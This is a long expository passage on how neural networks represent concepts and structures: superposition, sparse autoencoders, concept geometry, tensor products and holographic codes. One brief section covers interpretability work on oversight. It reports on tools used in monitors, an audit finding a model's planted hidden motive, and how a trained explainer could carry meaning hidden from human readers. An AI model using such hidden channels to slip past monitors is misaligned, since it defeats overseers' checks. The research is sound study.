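Word analogies had suggested something like the linear representation hypothesis since 2013, but the name became popular only after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features this way. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can call any feature that fails the test an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers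 a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

Lee and colleagues prefer to test one claim at a time, for a particular model, layer, feature and set of data. They also separate two questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a linear readout can find the feature in the vector, and whether the model uses the feature, so that changing it changes the output as expected.

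How accurately a linear classifier can read a concept from a network's vectors can depend on how the concept is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear classifier applied to the model's vectors classified pieces as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the categories were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent. The colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move, so working out whether a piece is black from whether it is "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is. Combining these two facts is an exclusive-or, which a linear classifier can't compute.

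### More concepts than dimensions

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. The cosine between two random directions averages 0 and typically has a size of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of the Llama 3 model mentioned earlier. The probability that its size exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−*n*ε²/2). Since *m* directions form about *m*²/2 pairs, there must be a set of *m* directions in which no pair exceeds ε as long as

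*m* < exp(*n*ε²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions if cosines may reach 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if they may reach 0.2.

Superposition is the proposal that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that a readout for one concept also picks up a little of the others. For example, a plane can hold three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

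| Concepts present | Sum | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading is the dot product of the sum with one concept's direction. If one concept is present, a unit that replaces negative values with zero gives the correct reading for all three. If two are present, it gives half the correct value for each of them and zero for the third. If all three are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

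Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. In 4,096 dimensions, 50 concepts of strength 1 with random directions add noise of about √(50/4096), or 0.11, to the reading for any absent concept. If the network treats a concept as present when its reading is above 0.5, it will wrongly detect about three in a million absent concepts. With 1,000 concepts present, the noise rises to 0.49, and it will wrongly detect more than 150,000 in a million.

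*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them linearly. A network therefore has enough room for a direction per concept, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks represent concepts this way.

### Finding a concept vector and adding it

If features overlap like this, looking at one neuron at a time won't separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the model's vectors. From a vector **f** it computes a long list of feature strengths **z**, and from these it rebuilds the vector:

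**z** = max(0, *W*ₑ**f** + **b**ₑ)

**f̂** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d

In a common version, training reduces

‖**f** − **f̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The list **z** is longer than **f**, often many times longer. Each column of *W*_d is a candidate concept vector, and the columns together are called a dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name a column after training, by reading the texts for which its *z*ᵢ is high.

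In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up the feature's activity, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. They also found features for security flaws in code, sycophancy and deception.

The last layer offers the simplest view of why adding a vector changes what a model writes. If we add α**a** to the final vector, the score of a token with output vector **u** rises by α(**a** · **u**). Suppose the text so far is "I have a", and the scores are 1 for "dog", 0 for "tiger" and 1 for "car". Let **a** be an animal direction whose dot product is 1 with both animals and 0 with "car". With α = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

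| | dog | tiger | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| After | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Words for animals become more likely overall, but "dog" is still 2.7 times as likely as "tiger". An ideal concept vector would change only its own concept.

In practice, researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, and the later layers transform it further. According to Lee and colleagues, the mathematical arguments for linear features apply only to the last layer, while experiments find the clearest features and the strongest effects in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference.

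Success with one feature also doesn't show that the whole vector is a sum of features. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's own vector at one layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power, so the autoencoders of that time missed a lot that the model used.

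Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. So a convincing label for a feature is weak evidence unless the same method fails on a random network, or the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

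### Is a bird an animal plus something more?

Hinton's scheme for inheritance implies a particular geometry. In the table above, *bird* is (1, 1, 0, 0) and *animal* on its own would be (1, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them, (0, 1, 0, 0), is at right angles to *animal*. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived the same relation from the linear representation hypothesis:

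**a**_animal · (**a**_mammal − **a**_animal) = 0

The reasoning is that changing an animal from a bird to a fish should not affect the probability that it is an animal. The slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) for the same work report such right angles in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, across the "is a" hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words. A category with members such as mammal, bird and fish becomes a shape with one corner for each member.

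*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the same code found the right angles and shapes again in meaningless categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Some of these right angles are unsurprising, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. Overlapping word lists can produce the rest. Suppose four unrelated words have unit vectors at right angles to each other, and the vector of a category is the average of its words. The category of all four words is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and a subcategory of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the larger category, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues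 use a more elaborate procedure than averaging, but a right angle alone doesn't show that a model has a hierarchy.

A harder test is whether the *order* of the distinctions follows the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. In the paper's data, the strength of association between two words falls off with the number of links *s* between them roughly as 1.967 e^(−1.235*s*). For the four words *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*, this formula gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for *bird* and *fish* (two links apart), and 0.014 for *bird* and *flower* (four links apart).

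The principal directions of the word vectors are the eigenvectors of this table of associations, and a larger eigenvalue means a more prominent direction:

| Direction | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All four words alike | 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |

Nava and Wyart prove that, for regular trees in general, the broad distinction comes before the narrow ones. They found the same order in word2vec and in Gemma's output vectors, and random groups of words would not produce it. But word2vec has no mechanism for categories, so the statistics of the text are enough to explain the pattern. The pattern shows that shared general components exist, as Hinton's scheme requires, but not that a model uses them to conclude that robins fly.

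Park and colleagues' method also covers only single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to the middle layers and to multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", a member of the category "baseball player".

### Days on a circle

Some concepts do not have their own direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put them far apart. If the days had seven unrelated directions, no day would be closer to one day than to another. On the circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so a turn of about 103 degrees moves two days ahead, for example from Saturday to Monday.

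This arrangement breaks the rule that features add up. If each day is a vector of length 1, Tuesday plus Thursday is a vector of length 1.25 that points exactly at Wednesday. A readout for single days would detect Wednesday, even though the text never mentioned it.

Lee and colleagues list further exceptions. The GRU, an older kind of network, records a token's position by the length of a vector instead of its direction. Several models place numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers, and a Llama model does something similar with the periodic table. Piantadosi and colleagues describe an earlier example of such a shape from psychology, the colour wheel that Roger Shepard recovered from people's judgements of how similar colours are.

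Together these cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against a version that allows a concept more than one dimension, since a circle still lies in a plane and a linear readout can find that plane. Whether a relation is linear also seems to depend on how often texts mention the related things together. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from countries to their capitals, which texts often mention together, but not from companies to their chief executives, which appear together less often.

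### Do two dictionaries agree?

Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary may also split a broad feature into narrower ones, and the broad one may disappear. These results are evidence against the idea that a network is built from a fixed set of concepts, because every well-trained autoencoder should find such a set.

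Peng and colleagues argue that fixed features, which they call atoms, could still exist. They prove that if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly and texts combine these atoms freely enough, no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per text. Any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features per text. An autoencoder too small for all the atoms should recover the most common ones in its training data, and a larger one should add rarer ones.

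They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and is allowed very few words. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" saves space until the person sees a tree in a field. Describing this tree then takes two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

This theory makes predictions that contradict the usual view of splitting. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

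- About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method, the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.
- Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further.

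These results are hard to explain if the features are only artefacts of the autoencoder. But about 30 per cent of the features in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger one, and up to three quarters depended on the kind of text. The models were also built for search and comparison, so their vectors may differ from those in the middle layers of a chatbot. Networks probably have stable directions for many common concepts, but no one has found a complete and unique list of concept vectors.

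Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the field should not have needed dictionaries. In 2020 he and his colleagues described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took such cases as signs of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now attributes them to weak tools and flaws in that model's design. With ordinary design improvements and the same training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

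Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function. Many neurons that seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things began with one meaning and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely.

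Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job. Even if the hypothesis is right, some superposition would remain. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a vector to the residual stream, the running vector that all the layers share. A language model has many more of these neurons than the stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. A neuron could therefore have one clear job while its vector still overlapped with those of other neurons.

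### From dictionaries to descriptions

Several leading teams have given up on a full inventory, at least for now. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the company's interpretability team describes a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly.

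Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into components people can understand and explain how these work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses tools for this in its monitors. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are needed more now because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

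One way to find individual concepts is the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Another approach produces a whole description of each vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy turns a vector from the original model into text, and the other turns the text back into a vector. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. The text serves the same role as the short list of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

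The descriptions can reveal things that the model has not yet written. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had planned the rhyme "rabbit" for a couplet. In another test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and asked automated auditors to find it without access to the model's training data. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for those with other tools.

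That is still a low rate, and the descriptions are sometimes wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic can catch such errors by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. The training also rewards only the reconstruction, so the two copies could, in principle, come to use details of wording to carry a different meaning from the one a human reader would take. The post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* makes a related objection, that such methods use one network that nobody fully understands to explain another.

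The tool generates hundreds of tokens to describe each vector. A column of a sparse autoencoder can have a short name such as "Golden Gate Bridge", but describing everything in a single vector from the middle of a language model apparently takes a paragraph.

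## How can one vector hold a structured expression?

The vectors for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* add up to the same total in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. A network therefore also has to record which element fills which position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. The problem also arises in vision. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, points out that if an object's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, a red circle and a blue triangle together give the same total as a red triangle and a blue circle.

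Adding word vectors loses word order even when the vectors are one-hot rather than distributed. Ferrone and Zanzotto add the one-hot vectors for "a cat catches a mouse" and get (1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), which counts each word correctly but would be the same for "a mouse catches a cat".

One remedy is to give each combination, such as cats-as-subject or cats-as-object, its own vector. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, this requires a million unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because a model would have to learn every combination independently. Another remedy is to reserve a block of units for each position. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, had a block for each of seven neighbouring letters. But the letter *a* uses different units in each block, and an eighth letter has no block.

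### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the positions vectors of their own. A structure becomes a set of fillers, such as *cats*, each paired with a role, such as subject. To bind a filler **f** to a role **r**, the network multiplies every component of **f** by every component of **r**. The result is the tensor product **f** ⊗ **r**, a matrix with the entry *f*ᵢ*r*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. The whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

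*T* = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …

This is a tensor product representation, or TPR. Here is an example with invented vectors, which leaves out the verb for now:

*cats* = (2, 1), *dogs* = (0, 3), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

With matrices written row by row, *cats* as subject is [[2, 2], [1, 1]] and *dogs* as object is [[0, 0], [3, −3]]. Their sum is

*T* = [[2, 2], [4, −2]]

If the dogs do the chasing, the same steps give [[2, −2], [4, 2]]. The two matrices differ, although *cats* + *dogs* is (2, 4) in both cases.

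To find the subject, we multiply *T* by the subject vector. This gives (2 + 2, 4 − 2) = (4, 2), and half of that is (2, 1), the vector for *cats*. Multiplying by the object vector gives (0, 6), and half of that is (0, 3), the vector for *dogs*. The same two steps applied to the other matrix give *dogs* as subject and *cats* as object.

The method works because row *i* of **f** ⊗ **r** is *f*ᵢ times **r**, so multiplying the matrix by any vector **u** gives **f** times the number **r** · **u**. For the whole structure,

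*T***u** = (**r**₁ · **u**)**f**₁ + (**r**₂ · **u**)**f**₂ + …

We therefore need a **u** whose dot product is 1 with the role we are asking about and 0 with all the others. When the roles are at right angles, as they are here, **u** can be the role vector divided by its squared length. The squared length is 2 for both roles, which explains the halving.

We can also use the same matrix to find which role a word fills. The vector (½, 0) has a dot product of 1 with *cats* and 0 with *dogs*, and multiplying it by *T* from the left gives (1, 1), the vector for the subject role. This takes a single operation however many positions there are, whereas a Lisp program would have to go through the list item by item. But if *cats* fills both roles, the operation returns the sum of the two role vectors, (2, 0).

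Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist schemes for structured data are special cases of this one. For example, if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix is [[2, 0], [1, 3]], with *cats* in the first column and *dogs* in the second. Each column is a block reserved for one role, as in NETtalk. With other role vectors, every number in the matrix can depend on every word. A network can compute the products with a separate unit to multiply each pair of filler and role components.

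### When unbinding is exact

Unbinding can be exact even when the role vectors are not at right angles, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we change the object role to (1, 0), so that *T* is [[2, 2], [4, 1]]. Multiplying *T* by the subject vector and halving now gives (2, 2.5), which is *cats* plus half of *dogs*. The correct unbinding vector for the subject is (0, 1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role (1, 1) and 0 with the object role (1, 0). Multiplying *T* by (0, 1) gives (2, 1), which is exactly *cats*.

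Two dimensions have room for only two independent roles. Let us go back to the original roles and add the verb, with *chase* = (3, 0) in the role (1, 0). The matrix becomes [[5, 2], [4, −2]], and asking for the subject returns (3.5, 1), or *cats* plus half of *chase*. Smolensky calls this intrusion. When we unbind role *i* with its own vector, the share of the filler in role *j* that leaks in is

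(**r**ⱼ · **r**ᵢ) / ‖**r**ᵢ‖²

If the role vectors are random and have length 1, their dot products are small, and the representation degrades gradually as bindings are added. For role vectors with 512 components, Smolensky's formula gives an average intrusion of about 0.035 per role. At about 29 bindings, the intrusions together would be as large as the right filler. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it adds the sizes of the intrusions and ignores their signs. If the fillers are unrelated and equally long, the 28 intrusions from the other bindings combine to only about a quarter of the length of the right filler.

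Even with perfect role vectors, we can't keep two sentences apart in a TPR if we simply add their matrices. The sum of "cats chase dogs" and "birds eat worms" has two subjects and two objects, with no record of which belong together. To prevent this, we need to bind each sentence to a further role of its own.

The other limit is that a linear readout cannot learn some distinctions between the matrices. Suppose a network should answer 1 to "cats run" and "dogs sleep", and 0 to "cats sleep" and "dogs run". Both pairs of sentences contain the same bindings, so the matrices for each pair have the same sum. A linear readout must therefore give both pairs the same total score, although the correct totals are 2 and 0. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and the network needs a hidden layer to solve it. Building sentences from shared bindings makes new combinations easy to encode, but it also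 makes it hard to attach arbitrary facts to particular combinations.

### Trees, and the cost of depth

Lisp puts one list inside another by storing a pointer. A TPR does it by using the matrix for a clause as a filler. To encode "Tom thinks cats chase dogs", we multiply every number in the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by every component of the role "what Tom thinks". A 2 × 2 matrix and a role with two components make a 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight numbers. To find the chaser, we unbind the outer role to get the matrix back, then unbind the subject role to get "cats".

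Smolensky uses this idea to reproduce the basic operations of Lisp. Each path through a tree has its own role. In (CATS, CHASE, DOGS), the role of DOGS is "the *car* of the *cdr* of the *cdr*", where *cdr* returns everything after the first item. *Car* is a fixed matrix that moves everything in the left branch up one level and sets the rest to zero. *Cons* moves two trees down one level, one into each branch, and adds them. Both operations act on all parts of a tree at once.

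Smolensky wanted networks to process a whole structure in parallel by weighing many soft constraints, not to run Lisp programs step by step in this way. He thought a network that ran programs like this would be just as brittle as symbolic AI.

The vector grows with each level of nesting. If a filler has 512 components and a role has 10, a flat structure takes 5,120 numbers, one level of nesting takes 51,200, and three levels take more than five million. Elements at different depths also produce blocks of different sizes, so a network can't add them directly and must pad them or store them side by side. According to Plate, Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, such as four levels.

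### Holographic reduced representations

Tony Plate, then at the University of Toronto, wanted a structure to take up no more space than one of its parts, so that it could serve as a part of something larger. Hinton had proposed such "reduced descriptions" in 1990 without giving a method for producing them. Plate's method, holographic reduced representations, binds two vectors by circular convolution:

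(**a** ⊛ **b**)ⱼ = Σₖ *a*ₖ *b*ⱼ₋ₖ

Both vectors have *n* components, numbered from 0, and the subscripts wrap around, so that −1 means *n* − 1. For three components, the result is

(*a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁, *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ + *a*₂*b*₂, *a*₀*b*₂ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₀)

These are the nine entries of the tensor product, added up in groups of three. In general, the operation compresses *n*² numbers to *n*.

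Some information has to be lost, and two dimensions are far too few. With the vectors from the earlier example, *cats* ⊛ subject and *dogs* ⊛ subject are both (3, 3), so it is impossible to tell which animal was the subject. Plate therefore uses vectors with hundreds of random components, which have an average of 0 and a variance of 1/*n*, so each vector has a length of about 1.

To unbind, we convolve with an approximate inverse **a**\*, which has the same components as **a** in a different order: the first stays in place and the others are reversed. Convolving **a**\* with **a** gives a vector whose first component is the sum of the squares of **a**, or about 1. Each of its other components is a sum of unrelated products that mostly cancel out. The result is close to (1, 0, 0, …), and convolution with that vector changes nothing, so

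**a**\* ⊛ (**a** ⊛ **x**) ≈ **x**

This approximation is rough because the *n* − 1 leftover components, each with a typical size of 1/√*n*, together add noise about as long as **x** itself. Every other pair in the sum adds about as much again. If the sum holds *k* pairs, the vector we get back has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(*k* + 1) with the right answer. For three pairs, the similarity is about 0.5, and the vector contains more noise than signal.

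It is still easy to recognise, because an unrelated vector with 512 components typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. Plate found that the required length is roughly

*n* = 4.5(*k* + 0.7) ln(*m* / 30*q*⁴)

where *m* is the number of vectors that might be in the sum and *q* is the accepted probability of making any error when identifying all the pairs. For three pairs from 1,024 candidates and a 1 per cent chance of error, this gives about 365 components. Ten pairs need about 1,060. A hundred times as many candidates would add only about 77 components to the figure for three pairs.

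This is an inefficient way to store information. Identifying three pairs from 1,024 candidates takes about 60 bits, which would fit in eight bytes. Plate accepts the inefficiency because the vectors can be compared without taking them apart. In his simulation, "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which has the same words in different roles.

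The simulation also included a nested sentence. With 512 components, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as

**s** = (**eat** + **agent** ⊛ **mark** + **object** ⊛ **fish**) / √3

and used **s** as a filler in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Asked for the agent of the simple sentence, the program got back a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark and 0.47 with John, the next best candidate. The scores were fairly close because the vectors for both men include a shared component for "person". When the program took Mark directly out of the longer sentence, in one step, his lead shrank to 0.27 against 0.23.

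Convolution also ignores the order of its inputs. The agent of an object and the object of an agent therefore get the same combined role, which can cause confusion in nested sentences. Plate reduces the risk by giving each verb its own roles, such as "agent of eating". Another solution is to shuffle the components of the two inputs differently before convolving them.

### Clean-up restores identity

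Before the program can use a noisy copy of *mark* as a symbol, it must identify the copy as the same Mark as in another sentence. It must also remove the noise, which would otherwise grow with every further operation. Plate's solution is a clean-up memory, which stores every vector the system might have to produce. Given a noisy vector **y**, it returns the stored vector most similar to **y**, or reports that none is similar enough.

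The sentence with three roles in two dimensions shows how this works:

| Role | Recovered vector | Cosine with *cats* | Cosine with *dogs* | Cosine with *chase* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | (3.5, 1) | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Object | (1.5, 3) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Verb | (5, 4) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

For the subject, the clean-up memory replaces (3.5, 1) with the stored vector for *cats*, (2, 1). It does the same with any other vector that is closer to *cats* than to the other stored vectors. Two such results with different errors therefore become identical, so a program can test them for exact equality, as Lisp's *eq* does with addresses. The next operation also starts without noise. Digital circuits similarly treat a range of voltages as a 1 and send on a standard voltage.

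This matters most in long computations. Plate describes a single vector that encodes a stack, a pile of items from which a program takes the top one first. Adding an item and removing it again slightly damages the rest of the stack, and the damage builds up with repetition. In Lisp, by contrast, *cdr* always undoes *cons* exactly. Cleaning up intermediate results prevents the damage from accumulating. In the nested sentence about hunger, for example, retrieving the whole clause "Mark ate the fish" and cleaning it up before extracting its agent restored the wider lead.

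Clean-up can return a wrong answer with no sign of the mistake. In the last row of the table, the intrusions are so large that the memory returns *cats* as the verb. Clean-up also works only if the right answer is already in memory. To clean up a new clause as a unit, the system must first store the clause's vector, much as Lisp must set aside a new pair of fields. In Plate's example with Mark, the program would find the right agent with a probability of at least 0.996 with three other people in memory, and 0.984 with a hundred. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts, who compare several ways of binding, describe a simulation by Plate with several thousand vectors in memory.

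Two identical cups, or the two sevens in 7 + 7, also seemed to lack exact identity. Plate gives each individual its own random vector and adds it to the vectors for that individual's features. Two cups can then share every feature and still be different items in the clean-up memory. The sevens don't need their own random vectors if they only have to be the same number in two places, because unbinding either role and cleaning up the result returns the same vector.

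### Bits, signs and permutations

In *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) treats Plate's scheme as one of a family of methods that compute with very long random vectors, using operations that produce new vectors of the same kind. Ross Gayler calls this family vector symbolic architectures. The methods differ mainly in how they bind vectors.

Kanerva's own scheme, the binary spatter code, uses vectors that are often 10,000 bits long. It binds two vectors by applying exclusive-or bit by bit. For example, 0110 and 0011 give 0101, and combining this with 0011 again returns 0110. Unbinding a single pair therefore introduces no error. Information is lost when the scheme bundles several pairs into one vector by taking a majority vote on each bit. With three pairs, unbinding returns a vector in which about 2,500 of the 10,000 bits are wrong. An unrelated vector differs from the returned one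 in about 5,000 bits, give or take 50, so a clean-up memory has almost no chance of choosing the wrong vector.

Gayler's scheme, multiply–add–permute, in its simplest form uses vectors whose components are 1 and −1. It binds two vectors by multiplying them position by position, and bundles the bound pairs by adding them. Unbinding from a sum of *k* pairs therefore gives a vector whose cosine with the right answer is about 1/√*k*, or 0.58 for three pairs. In *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, Monner and Reggia (2013) use the scheme to explain the memory of a small network they had trained to match sentences to scenes.

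Multiplying twice by the same vector of 1s and −1s returns the original vector, as applying exclusive-or twice does. This makes unbinding easy but causes errors in nested structures. In "Tom thinks Ann thinks cats sleep", the clause "cats sleep" is the object of an object. If both verbs use the same vector for the object role, the two multiplications cancel, and the clause appears to fill no role. Permuting the components (rearranging them in a fixed order) at each level prevents this, because the role vector is then different at each depth.

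*Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) outlines ways to show that these operations are computationally universal, meaning that they could carry out any computation, and proposes them as a programming layer for brain-inspired chips. But a universal machine needs unlimited storage, and a vector of fixed length and precision can't provide it. Even if every bit pattern could be used, 512 numbers of 16 bits each hold only 8,192 bits. The remaining storage has to come from outside the vector, for instance from a clean-up memory that keeps growing.

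Recent work brings most of these schemes under one formula. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues wrote the encoding of a structure as

**e** = *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

where *W* is a matrix that rearranges, mixes or compresses the numbers in the tensor product and **b** is a constant vector. Circular convolution fits this formula, with a *W* that adds up the entries in groups. So does multiplication position by position, where *W* keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product. If *W* loses nothing, unbinding remains exact even though no number in **e** has an obvious meaning. McCoy and colleagues found that vectors computed from the formula could replace those of several trained networks, including large language models, with little change in what the networks did.

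### Semantic pointers

In these schemes, the vectors for words can be random, and are then as arbitrary as Lisp symbols. Eliasmith argues in *Biological cognition* that random vectors wouldn't suit a brain, whose representations are mostly learned, and proposes "semantic pointers", vectors that carry a compressed version of what they point to. A pointer for *watermelon* would be similar to those for other fruit, and the brain could use it in reasoning without activating everything it knows about how watermelons look, feel and taste. It could use the pointer to recover those details when it needed them.

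Eliasmith's models usually bind these vectors by circular convolution, so they lose information as Plate's scheme does. The compression that produces the pointer is also lossy by design. In return, the pointer itself carries usable information, like the shared vector in GLOM and unlike a Lisp address.

As with superposition, a space has room for far more directions than it has dimensions. Eliasmith counts 36 in two dimensions and 413 in three if any two must be at least ten degrees apart. But these counts overstate how many concepts a system could use in structures, because a vector unbound from a sum of three pairs is typically 60 degrees from the right answer. With 512 components, a clean-up memory choosing between two concepts only ten degrees apart would return the wrong one about one time in eight.

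### An encoder that learns

Pollack (1988), in *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*, let a network learn how to bind. The method, known as RAAM, appeared in its best-known form in 1990. It uses a network with 2*d* inputs, *d* hidden units and 2*d* outputs, and trains it by backpropagation to reproduce its input. To encode the tree (cats (chase dogs)), it works from the bottom up:

1. The network receives the vectors for *chase* and *dogs*, each with *d* components. The pattern in its hidden units, **p**₁, becomes the vector for this pair.
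2. It receives *cats* and **p**₁. The new hidden pattern, **p**₂, is the vector for the whole tree.
3. To decode, the second half of the network expands **p**₂ into *cats* and **p**₁, and then **p**₁ into *chase* and *dogs*.

The hidden pattern for a left part **l** and a right part **r** is

**p** = σ(*A***l** + *B***r** + **c**)

where training determines the matrices *A* and *B* and the vector **c**, and σ squeezes each component into the range from 0 to 1. The two matrices do the work of roles. If we leave out σ and **c**, the whole tree is *A* **cats** + *BA* **chase** + *B*² **dogs**, so each position has its own product of matrices. Order matters, because *BA* and *AB* are usually different.

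Training can adapt the code to the trees that occur in the data, but it also makes the code's limits hard to predict. The decoder has to classify each vector it produces as either a word or a tree to expand further, and small errors at the top of a tree can grow on the way down. Blair's *Two Layer Digital RAAM* makes the method more robust by adding a layer to each half of the network and using whole numbers instead of real ones, which limits the build-up of error somewhat as clean-up does. In initial tests, this version was reliable for data sets with up to 300 subtrees.

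That figure applies to trees the network was trained on. Pollack describes RAAM as developing codes for finite training sets, and Plate objects that it learns slowly and that its success with new items and structures varies widely. The tensor product formula that encodes "cats chase dogs" is certain to work for "dogs chase cats" too, but a RAAM network that has learned the first sentence may not be able to encode the second.

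## Does systematic thought require classical symbols?

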